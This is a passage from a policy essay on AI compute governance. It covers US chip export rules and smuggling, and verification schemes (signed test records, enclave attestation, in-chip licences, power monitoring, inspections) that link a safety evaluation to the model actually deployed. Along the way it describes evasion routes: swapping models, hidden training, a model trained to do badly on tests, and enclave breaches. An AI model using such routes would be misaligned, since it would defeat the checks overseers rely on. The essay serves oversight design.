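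That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company could stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of 46 unconnected sites, but it would struggle to use them for a single training run. If the sites pooled their computing, the rule would count them together.

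Exporters must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, Commerce will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies after delivery, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs authorisation. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

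Licence requirements now cover more destinations too. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), they covered about 40 countries before November. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies if the supplier files monthly reports on buyers, destinations and quantities.

These checks on customers resemble the ones Heim and colleagues want from cloud providers, except that they leave out safety. An exporter may have to find out whether a data centre's customer is training a model for a Chinese company, but not whether anyone will test the model.

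Commerce may not have the authority for everything in the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers that Congress hasn't passed. A condition about safety testing would require an even broader reading of existing law, so Congress would probably have to authorise it explicitly.

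Congress may soon write other chip controls into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century.

| Rule or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November | Worldwide licences, national limits and approved data-centre operators |
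| Remote-access rule | In force since November 19 | Licences, checks on who owns a data centre's customers, and reports |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defence package | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits on renting chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence package | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips |
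| Match Act | Cleared for the defence package | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment |

Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Lau and colleagues describe a version of the Overwatch Act with a permanent ban instead of an 18-month one. None of these five measures, as lawyers and reporters describe them, makes access to chips depend on safety testing.

A testing condition on export licences would also miss most frontier training. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. An American company doesn't need an export licence to fill a data centre in Texas with chips, and the US government already tries to keep the best chips from China. The condition would therefore mainly affect the remaining tenth of cluster performance, which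 is in other countries. To cover Model A's successor, the government would need a domestic rule as well, perhaps one that applies to anyone who rents out or assembles tens of thousands of advanced chips.

### Smuggled chips and cheaper training

Smugglers have already got around existing controls. Gomes reports that the Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and a half. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1, 2026, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times.

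Other cases may be larger. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspect that it smuggled some to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the same assumed price, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips, enough to complete the whole run in 90 days.

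A frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably reveal their diversion. If 1% of the chips in a registry had gone missing, auditors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This is a better reply to concerns about diversion than Belfield's 2024 argument that diversion was relatively small, which looks less convincing now. The United States does not yet have a chip registry, but the Chip Security Act would be a step towards one.

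More efficient training is a harder problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under export restrictions, released its R1 model in January 2025 and claimed it rivalled leading models at a fraction of the cost. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four, which is below the limit in the November rule.

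Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to review it every couple of months. But each reduction would bring in more companies, until inspectors faced the same difficulty as with a threshold of 10²¹. A stronger reply is that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, so dangerous new abilities would tend to appear first at a few large companies. A condition on chips would then give everyone else time to prepare before those abilities became cheap to develop. This benefit is real but temporary. Belfield accepts that the case for these agreements would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on computing power or if developers got much better at training across scattered sites.

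### Rival suppliers

Placing a condition on some chips gives an advantage to any supplier that doesn't impose it. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against tighter controls, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market to improve its chips in. Belfield replies that the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that other companies have tried and failed to break into it. This is a good reason to expect the lead to last for some years, but a weaker reason to rely on it for an agreement that might take decades.

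If buyers believe they can earn access by meeting a safety condition, they have less need to pay for a rival industry than they would under a ban. Belfield points out that the Secure Chips Agreement would let China regain access by meeting the safeguards. But China might well not believe the offer, and Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely.

### Countries without chips

Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered the processors that AI needs. Many of the other countries can't train a frontier model, and running a published model on ordinary hardware is one of their few alternatives to sending data abroad. Gomes argues that restrictions without an alternative push people towards smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers that nobody audits. Belfield acknowledges that a chips agreement could draw criticism, as the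 nuclear treaty has, for dividing the world into countries that are allowed a technology and countries that aren't.

The diffusion rule had this fault because it set a national limit for Poland but not for Germany, and Poland could not have removed the limit by testing AI models more carefully. A standard that any country can meet would be fairer than a list of favoured countries, provided that poorer countries can afford to meet it. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would offer to monitor companies on a country's behalf, which would help with the cost, and would give countries without frontier developers seats on its board. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a consortium, open to all countries, that would track large computing clusters and study how unequal access affects growth, education and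 jobs.

Threatening to withhold advanced chips would have little effect on a country that has none, so certification would need to offer it something new. Subsidised time at monitored data centres would be a good offer. Gomes thinks it would keep more AI work where someone can audit it, though people determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere.

### Safety as cover for trade policy

The United States has given other countries reason to suspect that a safety condition would really serve its commercial interests. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, which does nothing to make the chips' use safer. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all matched the chip in the example, they could carry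 out 27 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

According to a congressional committee's account reported by The Straits Times, Commerce also showed its proposed conditions to Nvidia, which sought comments from two Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, and then explained their position to US officials. It isn't clear whether Commerce accepted any of their changes. Regulators often consult industry, and buyers may know which conditions are impractical, but a safety condition would do little if a customer could negotiate or pay to avoid it.

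Separating the safety judgement from the sale would make the condition more credible. Trager and colleagues would leave certification to an international board, with rules to stop any country from using it for unrelated political ends. A government acting alone could publish the evidence it wants to see and give written reasons when it refuses a licence. It could also apply the condition at home, so that an American developer would need the same record to rent 32,000 chips in Texas as a foreign rival would to rent them in Malaysia.

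## Proving that the record covers the model being run

A rule that makes release or computing power conditional on a testing record fails its purpose if a company can submit the record of one model and run another. The company might do this deliberately, or an engineer might load the wrong file. Customers would probably not notice, because they see only the model's answers. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, points out that today's evaluations can't give high confidence that the tester examined the right model or that nobody changed it afterwards.

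### Linking the test to the server

Suppose a law lets a cloud provider host Model A only while a valid record covers it. The provider could check this in four steps:

1. The developer computes the fingerprint of Model A's weights, which engineers call a hash. It begins 9f2c41.
2. The outside evaluator tests that file and signs a statement giving the hash, the tests, the results and an expiry date of July 18, 2027.
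3. Each server that loads Model A computes the hash again and issues a signed report of what it has loaded.
4. The provider checks that both signatures are genuine, that the hashes match and that the date hasn't passed. If any check fails, the provider doesn't let the server take customers.

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The evaluator keeps one secret and signs with it. Anyone can use the other, which is public, to confirm that the evaluator signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

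The server's report is harder to trust, because the developer controls the server and could program it to report 9f2c41 whatever it ran. The solution is an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an outsider can check what is inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that chip's signature. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the full list of hashes together with a random number the outsider has just supplied, which prevents the owner from reusing an old report. This signed report is called an attestation.

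The outsider can then rebuild the software from its public source code and check whether the hashes match. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to secret weights. The server software, which anyone can inspect, hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation, so the outsider never needs to see the weights.

An evaluator could also test the wrong file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the tests inside an enclave too. The hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, and the signed result goes into a public log. A server that later runs the model shuts down if the weights don't match the logged hash.

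| Link | What it shows about Model A | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The server has exactly the file that begins 9f2c41 | That the system prompt, filters and tools are the ones in the record |
| Signed test statement | The evaluator vouches for these results on that file | That the tests were hard enough or the elicitation thorough |
| Attestation | This server loaded that file with this software | What the developer's other servers are running |
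| Expiry check | The statement was still valid when the provider checked | That nobody has found a new fault since the evaluator signed |

### Same weights, different product

If the developer fixes January's jailbreak by replacing a filter, the weights don't change, so their hash still begins 9f2c41. A provider that checked only the hash couldn't tell the safe product from the one that gives people help with pathogens.

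*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists other settings that can change a model's answers without altering the weights file, including adjustments to its internal activity and to how it chooses each word. It proposes adding hashes of these settings to the attestation and recording every change in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which a funding agency publishes a signed list of the approved hashes for the model, the prompt template and the software, and an outside verifier compares the running system with the list. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that runs a tool only after every applicable safety check has passed, and produces signed evidence that it did so.

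Model A's evaluator could therefore sign a list containing the weights, version 12 of the system prompt, the filters and the permitted tools. But correcting a typo in the prompt would then produce a new hash and invalidate the approval. A sensible rule would let the developer sign small prompt changes and log them for later inspection, but require the evaluator to approve any change to a filter or tool.

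Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes its hash. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave do the compression and sign a statement that the new file came from the old one. The statement proves where the file came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their tests, a compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. A compressed version of Model A should be tested separately.

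Signing a test result does not make the test any better. If the evaluator's biology questions were too easy, the chain would still link a worthless result to the right model.

### Testing a model that neither side can copy

Enclaves can also keep an evaluator's test questions secret from the developer and the developer's weights secret from the evaluator. Each side encrypts its material before loading it and receives only the agreed results.

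Schnabl and colleagues showed in 2025 that this works on a small scale. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors without an AI chip and produced only about two tokens per second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, roughly 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), the type used for most AI work.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a much more practical trial. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU and tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, couldn't see the weights. The team estimates that this kind of enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, and found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

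The trial still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the team couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved operations. Outsiders couldn't exactly rebuild one layer of the enclave's software. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation for its own model on its own cloud. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a first trial. But a regulator checking a company it distrusted would need someone other than that company to verify the attestation.

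The hardware is improving quickly. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's last three generations of AI chips support enclaves and attestation, and the newest extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA lists that rack, which holds 72 GPUs, as in full production. One rack can run several copies of a model with a trillion weights, but a training cluster of 32,000 chips would fill about 445 racks. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026) in June, NVIDIA called it a challenge to attest the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in even one rack as a single system.

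Enclaves can also be breached. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, notes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in one older type. A developer also has far more opportunity to tamper than an ordinary cloud customer, because it has the servers in its own building for years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that such protection may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, but probably not against a determined government.

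### Rules inside the chip

A company with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider's permission to run a model. It could also truthfully attest that one server is running Model A while it runs a different model on another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this by building the checks into AI chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

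Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small security processor between it and the outside world. The processor could record what the chip did, sign statements about it and block work that broke the rules. Its design would be public so rival governments could search it for hidden weaknesses. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Engineers would have to build this around a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

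The rules could change through software updates. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it, such as five of seven governments. To make owners install updates, the chip could require a licence that expires. An owner could block an order to switch off before it reached the chip, but couldn't forge a renewal. If licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for at most three months.

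Petrie and colleagues also suggest building a standard evaluation into large training runs. The chips would pause training at intervals to test the unfinished model, and would not resume if the developer skipped the test or the model crossed a danger threshold. Conditions on chip sales can't do this, because they apply before there is a model to test.

Only automated tests could work this way, which rules out trials that recruit people, such as biology students. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. A chip also can't detect what someone intends to do with an answer. Searching for software flaws, for example, looks much the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

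### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. If it fitted easily into existing machines, data centres could have it in two to four years. If chip designers had to build it in, they would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a transition that began in January 2027 would end between late 2030 and late 2034. IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, that would stop at a mature prototype and leave the rest to industry.

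In 2025 the designers hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks unachievable, since Gomes reported in April 2026 that full control built into chips was not yet available for most hardware.

Simpler licence checks would take up little room on a chip. Ansari describes a design that spreads thousands of them across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand checks would use at most 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. But this design would still require a new generation of chips.

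Sensors outside the chip could be ready sooner. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained to recognize the permitted work, answering users and sitting idle, raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

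That is an impressive result for a device the operator can't reprogram, although the model had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The method also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes that recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. For Model A, the probe could detect that the developer was using its customer servers to train a successor, but not that it had swapped Model A for another model of similar size.

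### Simpler checks

Several methods need no new chips, including physical inspections, which Ansari rates as usable now. An inspector could arrive at Model A's data centre without warning, choose 20 servers and compute the hash of the weights on each. Inspections are probably the best value of all the methods for a national regulator, because they are cheap and the developer can't predict which servers the inspector will pick. But an inspection shows only what was there that day, and frequent visits to every site would take a lot of staff.

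Cloud providers' billing and power records are also available now. They could show that Model A's developer was using ten times the computing it had declared, but not which weights it was running. They don't cover a developer's own data centres.

A regulator could instead check a sample of answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company hosting a model saves some of the intermediate numbers behind each answer. A checker later recomputes selected parts inside an enclave, and the numbers won't match if the company used a different model. If the developer had used another model for 2% of Model A's answers, checking 150 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But the checker has to draw the sample from all customers, because a developer that switched models for a single client could easily escape a check that left that client out.

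In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose attaching devices to every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. The devices would store hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The scheme would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work, but the developer and the auditor would need a secure place to examine customers' private conversations.

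Domestic regulators could start almost immediately with signed test statements and surprise inspections, then add attestation as developers buy newer racks. Waiting for perfect hardware would leave them relying on a developer's word for years. Rival governments have much less reason to trust each other's inspectors, so they have the most to gain from the sealed chips.

### Who holds the keys

Someone who stole the evaluator's signing key could approve a model that nobody had tested. A public log would help, because the evaluator would see an approval it hadn't issued. An attestation also depends on keys, in this case the chip manufacturer's, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together to defeat it.

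Expiring chip licences would give their issuer much more power. The US government got Fable 5 switched off around the world with just a letter to one company. If it alone renewed chip licences, it could also stop a hospital network or bank in another country from running its own models on chips it had bought. Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable, and adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the power.

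Requiring several governments to sign each renewal still lets a minority switch off the chips. If five of seven must sign, no single government can do so, but any three can by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne would let the number of required signatures vary by decision. A good use of this would be to require two signatures to renew the existing rules and five to change them.

One option is to let a basic set of permitted uses continue after a licence expires. This would protect owners from blackmail, but nobody could force them to install a repair if the rules for those uses turned out to be flawed. Using the chips only to prove what they have done, with no way to shut them down, would avoid most of the danger of abuse. Regulators would then have to rely on fines and inspections, as they do in most other industries.

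Countries would also need to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest international monitoring of production and close examination of one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, these examinations would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Examining three in every thousand would raise that to about 95%, which seems worth the cost because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

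### Chips already sold

Data centres already hold huge numbers of chips without these features. Owners could add some protection by replacing the network cards that connect the chips, or by putting whole racks behind seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne think companies other than the chip's designer might be able to supply such a card, though data-centre operators would have to cooperate. They also propose registering powerful chips that lack the features, so that nobody could secretly collect enough of them for a large training run.

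Older chips could also still run a stolen or published copy of Model A, with no attestation, licence or filter. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most computation-intensive work. They suggest keeping the most dangerous models encrypted so that they run only on approved chips with their safeguards in place. That would work only if nobody had already copied the unencrypted weights, so developers would have to start encrypting them during training, well before the safety testing record was complete.
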